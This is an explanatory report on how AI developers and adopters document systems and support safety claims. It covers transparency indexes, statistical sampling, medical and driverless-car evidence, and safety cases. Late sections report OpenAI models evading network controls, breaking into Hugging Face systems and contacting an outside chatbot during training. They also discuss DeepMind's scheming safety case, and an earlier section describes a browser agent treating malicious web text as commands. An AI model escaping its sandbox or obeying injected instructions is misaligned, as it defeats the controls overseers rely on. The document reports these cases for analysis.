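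Twelve of the 13 companies published capability test results when they released their models, but only four published risk test results. Three published evidence that their safeguards work. A model can score well on a test because it has already seen the questions, but no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Wan and colleagues observe that good capability results help sell a product, while risk results could invite lawsuits.

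A high score means that a company disclosed a lot. It doesn't directly measure the model's quality, so a company could earn points by publishing terrible safety results. Scores also depend on effort. Talking to the researchers after the first round of scoring raised companies' scores by almost ten points on average, and IBM laid out nearly all its answers in the format of the researchers' examples. Still, the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. The researchers suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they take on some of a model's risk. If so, the hospital's purchasing department would have more influence over disclosure than it may realise.

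Results differ when other questions are asked. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for AI in the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the documentation rules in the European Union's AI Act. The models averaged 64% of the available points, and several from Google, Meta and OpenAI received 74%. Anyone can download those models, whereas the index scored each company's main model, which Google and OpenAI offered only through their own services.

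### Did companies become more secretive?

The index's average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.7. Part of the fall comes from changes in how the researchers measured transparency, though Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the fall as a decline in transparency.

Of the 100 questions in the 2025 test, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones, and nine were unchanged. Several questions also became harder. Under the old rules, for example, a company could earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", which gives customers no useful information.

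They also gathered information differently. In 2024 all 14 companies wrote their own reports, often revealing facts they had never published. In 2025 only seven of the 23 companies invited agreed to do so, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources. The seven that wrote their own averaged 54, and the other six averaged 25. It is probably fairest to compare the 54 with the 58 from 2024, which makes the fall about 4 points instead of 17.

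Seven companies wrote reports in both years. Five scored lower in 2025, with Meta down 29 points and OpenAI down 14, but IBM gained 31 and Writer 16, which offset most of the losses. This comparison is imperfect because the companies that still took part may be more open than those that dropped out.

Searching by hand misses relevant material. In 2025, the researchers had an AI agent search alongside them for the six companies that wrote no report. On average, the agent found relevant material they had missed on 13 questions per company, and missed material they had found on eight. Missed material also affects the 2023 scores, because the researchers compiled every report themselves that year.

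The best evidence of growing secrecy is therefore the specific facts that companies stopped disclosing. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but withheld it in 2025. OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. The drop from 14 willing participants to seven also suggests less openness, regardless of the scores. The 2025 edition is still the latest on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) page, so nobody has yet repeated the new questions to measure the trend.

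### AI agents

Documentation is thinner for AI agents, which might book travel or update a customer database on a user's behalf. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers generally said plenty about what their agents could do but much less about safety. The second edition, by Staufer and colleagues, is the latest on the index's website and covers 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025.

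The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents, such as test results, outside testing and known incidents. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Twenty-five agents had no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and 23 had no information about outside testing. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with something under all eight headings. The agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information under one heading.

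A developer with an empty entry may still have tested its agent. The researchers used only public information and what companies told them, and did not test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 replied with substantive comments. A customer who needs to know whether anyone tested the agent has to rely on much the same information.

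Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nearly all the others run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish system cards for the models. But an agent can fail because of the tools, memory and permissions that another company has added. In 2025, for example, security researchers showed that Perplexity's Comet, a web browser that carries out tasks for its user, might treat text on a malicious web page as a command. Tests of the underlying model alone may not reveal that kind of weakness.

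The hospital could have the same problem if its supplier built the drafting system on another company's model. The supplier's sales documents might include an excellent system card for the model but nothing about how the drafting system reads patients' records or fills in doses.

### Does anyone read these documents?

Most people affected by an AI system will never open its documentation. Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. Only 29% of the users had heard of or used system cards, compared with 73% of the builders and 68% of the policy specialists. Users who knew of system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders. The researchers recruited participants partly through an online panel and partly through acquaintances, so the exact figures may not hold for the wider public, but the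 gap in awareness is large.

The usual defence is that these documents are for experts who check systems on other people's behalf. Few patients read the data sheet for an infusion pump, but they are safer if a hospital engineer does. This defence applies Knowles and Richards's argument about public trust to documents. The transparency index is an example. Its researchers spent a year on questions and reports that no ordinary customer would read, and produced scores that a journalist or buyer can use quickly.

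The defence works only if those experts exist, have time to read a 200-page system card, and can act on what they find. If the hospital's pharmacist reads that nobody tested the model on children's doses but has no say in where the hospital uses it, she can't use that information to protect children. Publishing more can even make the experts' job harder, because they have to search through more text to find what matters.

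The defence also does not excuse telling affected people nothing. Smith and colleagues asked users which kinds of information would help them most in different situations. In an everyday, low-stakes example, 12% chose a statement of what the system should and should not be used for, compared with 44% when the example was a question about health. The hospital could help patients more by printing two lines on each discharge sheet than by giving them a link to the system card. The lines would say that AI drafted the sheet, that a named nurse checked it, and which number to call if a dose looks wrong.

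### The cost of candour

A second objection is that honest documentation hurts the organisations that write it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca et al., 2026) argues that when a company describes its system's weaknesses, regulators, litigants and competitors can use that information against it. A risk that the company wrote down and did not fix can do it more damage in court than one it never acknowledged, and a rival that says little avoids these problems. The honest company may also gain little trust, because customers cannot tell whether its statements are true. They are likely to discount every company's claims equally, as used-car buyers do when they cannot tell a good car from a bad one.

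The argument is plausible, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues give little evidence of how large these costs are. They also propose independent certification as the remedy, so their case is stronger if voluntary disclosure fails. The transparency index offers some indirect support for their argument. All 13 companies publish their terms of use, which can help them defend themselves in court, but most withhold the risk results that could help someone sue them. Companies have other reasons for silence. Google told the index's researchers that details of its training data could help people poison that data, and that figures on computing power could expose trade secrets.

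IBM's score of 95 shows that a large company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But its customers are mostly other companies, which may reward openness more than the public does. Staying silent is also risky, because if the truth comes out, a company that hid a known danger looks worse than one that warned its customers.

Mandatory disclosure would solve part of the problem. Suppose the hospital finds three harmful errors in its sample of 4,000 sheets and publishes them, while another hospital says only that its system is safe. Patients and lawyers would target the first hospital. If both had to publish their rate of harmful errors, measured in the same way, the first might prove safer, and the second would no longer benefit from saying nothing.

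Lawmakers have begun to require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, one of the topics companies in the index are most secretive about. Wan and colleagues expect the European rule to make companies more open about their data, but they finished their study before penalties took effect in August 2026. They also note that the Act requires fairly little public disclosure. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored 11 points higher than those that had not, but the researchers do not think the code caused the difference, because it was published midway through their study.

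Companies can still be sued when documentation is mandatory, so lawyers will tend to steer them towards wording that satisfies the rule and admits as little as possible. Vague rules make this easy, and many require new documentation after a "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining either term. Abraham and Bucknall propose measurable triggers. A large enough shift in test scores would require a fresh evaluation, a smaller drift in behaviour updated documents, and any change to filters, tools or standing instructions a public notice. They acknowledge that companies might learn to keep their scores steady on the official tests while the system changed in other ways.

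Mandatory figures can also penalise careful organisations. A hospital whose pharmacists spend twenty minutes on each sheet will find more errors than one whose pharmacists spend two, and will have to publish a worse number. Unless the rule also sets how thoroughly hospitals must check, and somebody verifies that they do, the easiest way to report fewer errors is to check less thoroughly.

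## How much testing does it take to support a claim about a system in use?

The hospital backed its claim about discharge sheets by having pharmacists recheck 4,000 of them. The underlying model's score on a medical benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers, would have been weak evidence about what happens to the hospital's patients, though quoting it would have saved the pharmacists' time. Developers publish benchmark scores for almost every new model.

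### Benchmarks and real work

A benchmark for discharge instructions might give a model 500 tidy patient records and compare its drafts with instructions that experts wrote. The hospital's records include medicine lists that nobody has updated for years and notes that doctors pasted from earlier visits. Its nurses, unlike the experts who grade the benchmark, have to free beds by noon. Developers also have an incentive to improve whatever the benchmark measures, since customers compare scores.

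More errors can reach patients after a hospital switches to a more accurate model if staff check its drafts less carefully. Suppose one model makes 10 harmful errors in every 1,000 drafts and wary nurses catch 95% of them, so 0.5 per 1,000 reach patients. The hospital then buys a better model that makes only 4, but its drafts look so good that nurses catch just 70% of the errors, and 1.2 per 1,000 reach patients. The new model would score better on benchmarks of draft accuracy, but the hospital's claim that fewer than 1 harmful error per 1,000 drafts reaches patients would now be false.

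In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared AI models' benchmark scores with their performance on its own staff's work. It graded the results by hand, and none of six recent models met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, but on these tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings.

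A buyer who looked only at the index would have thought the two models were interchangeable. Epoch AI's results don't show which model a hospital should choose either, because a research group's tasks are very different from work on discharge sheets. The hospital would have to test both models on its own records, with its own nurses.

Some tests fall between a benchmark and full deployment. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a NIST pilot that examined seven applications from five organisations at three levels: model testing, red teaming (trying to make the application misbehave) and field testing. The scenarios included meal planning, where a bad answer does a tester very little harm. A field test can show how people phrase their requests, but it may not show how they behave when they are tired and somebody could get hurt.

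### The rule of three

If the hospital checks signed sheets instead of benchmark answers, it still has to decide how many to check. Suppose every sheet has the same chance, p, of containing a harmful error. The chance that n sheets contain no harmful errors is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the error rate p is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 sheets will contain no errors 37% of the time, so a clean sample of that size is poor evidence that the true rate is lower. A sample of 3,000 will be clean only 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 1 in 1,000 the 95% upper bound on the error rate after a clean sample of 3,000, because a system with a higher rate would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time.

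For other sample sizes, the upper bound after a clean sample is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the pharmacists find errors, the 3 increases and the hospital needs more sheets.

| Harmful errors found | Sheets needed to support "fewer than 1 in 1,000" | Upper bound if the sample was 4,000 sheets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | 0.75 per 1,000 |
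| 1 | About 4,750 | 1.2 per 1,000 |
| 2 | About 6,300 | 1.6 per 1,000 |
| 3 | About 7,750 | 1.9 per 1,000 |

The hospital found no harmful errors in 4,000 sheets, which is enough to support its claim, but a single error would have left the claim unsupported. With three, the hospital could truthfully report a rate of 0.75 per 1,000 in its sample, which would appear to pass, although the true rate might be almost 2 per 1,000.

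Good systems often fail this test. A system that makes harmful errors at half the claimed rate, 1 in 2,000, has only a 22% chance of producing 3,000 sheets without one. A claim that fails the test may therefore still be true, and a hospital that wants a fair chance of supporting a true claim should plan a larger sample and allow for a few errors.

The hospital also has to choose the sample size in advance. If the pharmacists plan to check 3,000 sheets, find one error, and carry on to 4,750 in the hope of finding no more, they give the system a second chance to pass. Either sample size would be valid if chosen in advance, but the second chance raises the probability of passing a system whose true error rate is 1 in 1,000 from 5% to nearly 8%. Extending the sample repeatedly until the result looked good would raise it further.

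### When the numbers stop applying

The rule assumes that the hospital picks sheets at random from those its claim covers, that errors occur independently, that the checkers catch every harmful error, and that the error rate stays the same. Real hospitals will break all of these assumptions to some degree.

Checkers miss some errors, so the hospital has to check more sheets. If the pharmacists catch only half of the harmful errors, it needs 6,000 clean sheets instead of 3,000. The hospital could estimate how many errors they miss by planting known ones in some copies of the sheets, much as airports test baggage screeners with planted items.

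Errors also come in clusters. If the system misreads one common way of writing insulin doses, it may get twenty sheets wrong one week and none the next. Checking 3,000 sheets from a single week would then give much weaker evidence than checking 3,000 spread over a year, because the fault might not appear that week.

An average error rate can hide a higher rate in one group. Suppose 5% of patients take blood thinners. A sample of 3,000 sheets with no harmful errors would include only about 150 of theirs, so it could not rule out a harmful error rate as high as 3/150, or 2%, for those patients. Supporting the original claim for them alone would require 3,000 of their sheets, which would take about three years to collect because the hospital discharges only about 1,000 such patients a year. Supporting it for children would need a new sample, because the old one contains none.

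Updates cause the most trouble because, strictly, a new version of the system has no evidence behind it. At 20,000 discharges a year, the hospital produces about 1,700 sheets a month, so if the developer updates the system monthly, even checking every sheet would not yield 3,000 from one version. The hospital could reasonably argue that a small update leaves most of the old evidence relevant, but that is a judgement about the software, which the sample cannot prove. At twenty minutes a sheet, 3,000 checks would also take a pharmacist 1,000 hours, more than half a working year. The prospect of repeating that work after an update is a good reason to insist on a fixed version in the contract.

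### A trial that counted missed cancers

The hospital's claim is about an absolute rate. Buyers often care more about whether patients do better with a system than without it, and a randomised trial is the most reliable way to find out. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports one from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each breast scan. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the usual double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read a scan and helped them detect cancers.

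The trial assigned women to groups at random, so the groups should have been alike in age, risk and everything else that might affect the result. It also tested the whole procedure, including how radiologists reacted to the AI, whereas a benchmark would have tested only how the software scored old scans.

The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after the last screening found nothing. A benchmark built from old screening results can't easily count these, because everyone thought the women were healthy at the time. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports rates per 1,000 women of 1.55 with AI and 1.76 without.

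In a trial of almost 106,000 women, there were roughly 82 interval cancers in the group screened with AI and 93 in the other. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but with so few cases the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a reduction of about a third to an increase of nearly a fifth. The researchers had planned for this and set out to show that AI was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin they had fixed beforehand. They succeeded, but they did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

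The evidence on detection is stronger. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose scans are harder to read, screening found 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without it. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). A screening service short of radiologists might well adopt AI on evidence that it performs no worse and greatly reduces their work.

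The trial supports a claim about this software in a Swedish screening programme. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each scan, so a hospital there would be comparing AI with a different usual practice. Nearly five years also passed between the first woman's enrolment and the main result, and few AI products stay unchanged for that long.

### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital that can't wait five years can at least test a product on its own patients before relying on it. Researchers had good reason to recommend this by 2022. *Trust in Clinical AI*, by Browne, Bakker and colleagues, noted that year that many models had outperformed clinicians in controlled settings but few had reached everyday practice. In one study it cites, pathologists wanted to know how many cases a model had been trained on, and what kinds, before they would trust it on their own cases.

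The best-known example of what such a test can reveal is from 2021. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many US hospitals, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although outsiders had published little about how well it worked. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the model's scores against 38,455 stays at their own hospital.

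The Michigan researchers measured how often the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this measure and a perfect model 1. Epic's documents reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the alarms were correct. The model did identify 183 patients whom doctors had not treated in time, 7% of those with sepsis.

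Epic disputed the findings and argued that hospitals have to tune the model to their own patients. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that the company had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and started advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. This advice implies that test results from elsewhere are not enough to justify relying on the model at a new hospital.

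A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), suggests how a model can perform much better in an evaluation than on a ward. The Epic model scored 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. On predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test they order when they suspect a serious infection, it did about as well as a coin toss. The model was probably picking up signs in the record that doctors were already worried, so even a correct prediction could be useless to them.

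Before looking at any results, the hospital with the drafting system should define success by what helps the patient. Both Michigan studies come from one health system, and the model may have worked better at other hospitals, but most of them could not have known because they had not checked.

### Waymo's crash record

Very few organisations can offer as much evidence from real use as Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 injury crashes over the full distance, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000.

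Waymo had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where human drivers would have had about 58. The small count hardly matters here because even the upper bound for three events, about 7.75, would leave Waymo 87% below the human rate.

Nobody randomly assigned these trips to Waymo's cars or human drivers, so the result depends on choosing a fair comparison. Waymo uses police reports and mileage from the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Location makes a large difference, because human drivers in these figures have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

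People also fail to report many crashes to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, its 82% advantage would shrink to about 74%. Its advantage is also 82% for crashes in which an airbag inflated, where it makes no such correction, so the correction is unlikely to explain the result.

It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare with. The human figures include drunk drivers, exhausted ones and people in old cars. This makes sense for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because those people are on its roads. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver would want a comparison with taxi drivers, but Waymo says no public data exist for taxis. It does cite a study carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 90% fewer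 injury claims than drivers of recent cars.

Researchers outside the company have reached similar conclusions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, sorted the crash reports itself and kept only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

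Even this check relies on Waymo for the number of miles driven, which companies do not have to report. Only Waymo volunteers it, so the institute couldn't calculate crash rates for its competitors. The public therefore has no way to tell whether any of them is as safe as Waymo.

These figures cover only city streets, because Waymo's cars have driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. Fortune reported in November 2026 that California had barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on the 11th of that month. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no crashes or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars kept operating in cities.

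The suspension is consistent with the 82% figure, because that claim did not cover construction closures on freeways, just as the hospital's claim does not cover children. The suspension also shows a limit of counting crashes. A car that drives into a closed road and hits nothing adds miles but no crashes, so the record looks slightly better. An organisation that measures only injuries will learn about some dangerous behaviour late, which is a reason to count near misses as well.

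Deaths are too rare for Waymo's record to show how its cars compare with human drivers on fatal crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as American drivers. That figure follows from the rule of three and the death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo's total is close to 275 million miles, but the company says it cannot yet judge deaths separately. The total also includes every version of its software since the service began, so it describes the fleet's history better than the version it will use next. To decide whether a new version is ready, Waymo relies on a safety case, an argument that combines many kinds of evidence.

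### Releasing a system in stages

Waymo had to put its cars on the road before it could collect so much evidence. Staged release can limit the harm while the evidence is being collected. An organisation starts with few users and close supervision, then relaxes the supervision as good results accumulate.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot by the company Nolla Health, whose app can prescribe creams and other topical treatments for acne without a doctor's visit. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample. The app can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and it does not handle severe acne. Nolla reports that clinicians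 agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in real cases.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants Nolla temporary relief from some state rules but does not endorse it. A patient might still take the state's permission as a sign that the system is safe.

The Utah Department of Commerce describes a stricter pilot by another company, Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. Physicians check the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time. They check the next 1,000 afterwards, and the required agreement rate rises to 99%. The rule of three gives a rough idea of what these stages could detect.

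| Cases reviewed | Highest rate of harm that a clean result leaves possible | Chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 1 in 33 | 10% |
| 250 (Legion, first stage) | 1 in 83 | 22% |
| 500 (Nolla, second stage) | 1 in 167 | 39% |
| 1,000 (Legion, second stage) | 1 in 333 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 95% |

So Nolla's stages are good at finding common harms but could not reliably detect a rare one. If the AI chose badly for one patient in ten, the first stage would almost certainly reveal it, and a physician could stop each bad prescription before it reached anyone. That may be a sensible amount of caution for acne creams, where most mistakes mean irritated skin, but the same numbers would be hard to defend for a medicine that could kill one patient in 1,000.

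Legion's pass marks also allow more disagreement than they appear to. Nine disagreements in 1,000 requests would meet the 99% mark, but the true rate could then be nearly 16 in 1,000. To be 95% confident that physicians would agree more than 99% of the time, the state could allow no more than four disagreements.

A small sample supports even less when cases vary, because each kind of case gets fewer tests. In a third Utah pilot, the company Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients as they come in and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If each patient renewed one drug, there would be between six and seven reviews per drug on average, and a rarely used drug might get none.

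It also matters who does the reviewing. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians in the first five months, but the sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own. The state has since begun an independent review. Any physician who sees the AI's answer first may go along with it, which would inflate agreement. Doctronic does grade each disagreement by how much harm it could have done, which is more informative than a percentage. About three months in, none had rated above "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office did not yet have solid evidence about benefits, because most of them are measured in later stages.

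Reviewing prescriptions, however carefully, can't detect a harm that appears only after treatment starts. A physician may look at a photo of a patient's face, agree that a cream is suitable, and never hear about the allergic reaction a week later. To support a claim of fewer than 1 serious reaction in 1,000 patients, Nolla would have to follow up about 3,000 patients after treatment and find no serious reactions. It could do much of this by sending every patient a short questionnaire, which would cost far less than a physician's time. It could then phone those who did not reply, in case they had stopped using the app because the treatment hurt them.

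## How does a safety case turn evidence into a decision?

By now the hospital might have a system card for its drafting system, a clean sample of 4,000 signed sheets and a plan for a staged release. Somebody still has to decide whether nurses can start using the system on Monday. Each document covers only part of that question, and a safety case shows how the parts fit together. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

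### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim about a particular system in a particular use. Sub-claims support the top claim and, taken together, should make it true. Evidence such as test results, logs or inspection reports supports each sub-claim. The argument is the reasoning that connects these levels. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines it as a rule that links what people know or assume to the claim they are examining.

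Authors often draw the case as a tree. Claims–Arguments–Evidence notation uses a different shape for each of the three elements. Goal Structuring Notation calls the claims "goals" and the evidence "solutions". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that about three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation by 2014.

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. It can cast doubt on the evidence, on a sub-claim, or on the step from the evidence to the sub-claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a stricter version of the method, asks people writing a safety case to search thoroughly for defeaters. They must then show that each one does not apply, or change the system or the case until it doesn't.

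### A small case for the hospital

The hospital's top claim, which it has already published, is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 signed sheets has a harmful error. The claim covers sheets drafted with version 4.2 of the system for adults on medical and surgical wards. The case might rest on four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 drafts in 1,000 contain a harmful error | Pharmacists checked 2,000 unsigned drafts and found 11 harmful errors | The drafts came from a quiet month with few complicated patients |
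| Nurses and doctors catch at least 90% of those errors | They caught 380 of 400 errors that pharmacists had planted in drafts | They read carefully because they knew about the test |
| The wards use the system only as tested | Access logs show version 4.2, on adult wards only | A nurse on the children's ward borrows a colleague's login |
| The hospital will notice if either rate gets worse, and stop | Pharmacists plant more errors every month, and the medical director can switch the system off | The pharmacists skip the months when they are short of staff |

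The first two sub-claims together support the top one. If fewer than 10 drafts in 1,000 have a harmful error and staff miss at most a tenth of those errors, fewer than 1 draft in 1,000 will reach a patient with a harmful error. Planted errors don't add to this figure because a pharmacist removes any that staff miss before the sheet goes out. But this step has its own defeater. Pharmacists may plant obvious errors, such as a dose ten times too high, while the system's real errors are mostly missing warnings, which are harder to spot. Staff could then pass the test by catching 95% of the planted errors and still miss a third of the system's harmful errors.

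If nurses stop reading the drafts carefully, the second sub-claim fails. If they caught only 70% of errors, about 1.7 harmful errors per 1,000 drafts would reach patients, even at the measured rate of 5.5 per 1,000. The top claim would then be false although the software had not changed. The 4,000 clean sheets would not show otherwise, because they date from when nurses were still reading carefully. The main advantage of a safety case over a good test result is that it shows what the result depended on, in this case the nurses, and therefore what the hospital has to keep checking.

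The medical director still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. UK safety law has the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the person responsible has to keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Meeting the target in the top claim may therefore not be enough. About 1,000 of the hospital's patients each year take blood thinners, and a second check by a pharmacist, at twenty minutes a sheet, would take about 330 hours a year. If that prevented a few serious bleeds, the medical director might have to pay for it before approving the system.

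The same structure can support claims about things other than injury. *Justified Trust in AI Fairness Assessment using Existing Metadata Entities* uses claims and evidence to assess whether a credit-risk system is fair.

### From nuclear plants to driverless cars

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Offshore oil followed in 1992, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and the railways soon after. Military aviation made them a requirement in the early 2000s. In these industries the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to argue that its plant, platform or railway meets it. This approach suits a new technology that has no detailed rules yet, but it depends on someone being competent to judge the argument.

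Safety cases reached driverless cars through UL 4600, a standard that the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. It expects a company to write a safety case for its self-driving vehicle and lists at length the hazards and common mistakes the case must address. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular road test. An independent assessor must check the case, and the company must attach measurable indicators to its claims and keep tracking them once the cars are on the road. For instance, if a case claims that the car stays out of closed roads, each time the car enters one counts against the claim even if it hits nothing, as when Waymo's cars drove into the freeway closure.

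AI laboratories began adopting safety cases in about 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published templates. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety-case tradition, think the laboratories use the name but omit much of the method. In nuclear power or aviation, engineers start the case at the design stage and keep it up to date until the system retires. In most AI safety cases, developers argue at release that tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the argument for an aircraft's safety.

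### What OpenAI has committed to

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened its rules afterwards. In September, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training. The paper described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

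OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the path from training to release into three stages: research, use by staff and use by the public. Before a model moves to the next stage, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes what each review involves.

Before staff can use a model outside its sealed research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as its developers intend (its alignment) and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests look for specific failures, such as evading security restrictions. Others replay records of real programming work to see how the model would have behaved. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

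Release requires more safety tests, automated attacks on the model's safeguards and a published system card. Outside organisations also test the most capable models, and OpenAI reviews the alerts its monitoring raised while staff used the model. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or hold back the release.

An incident in September shows how a defeater can emerge in practice. OpenAI's argument for safe training relied on its models having no internet access. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.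 It now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The claim that the models had no internet access was false, but the monitoring, which supported a different part of the argument, did work, although slowly.

It is less clear how much outsiders should trust the reviews. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which the company has been rewriting since August 2026, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people who build the model, argue for its safety and approve it therefore mostly work for the same company. In November, OpenAI also began letting four outside research groups assess its models from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

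### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Outsiders can examine a safety case properly only if the developer publishes it. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do such harm. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of the two.

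*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports what six reviewers found after working on the safety case for about a day a week over three months. The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument, but they could not tell exactly what it covered. The case did not define "severe harm", and it applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

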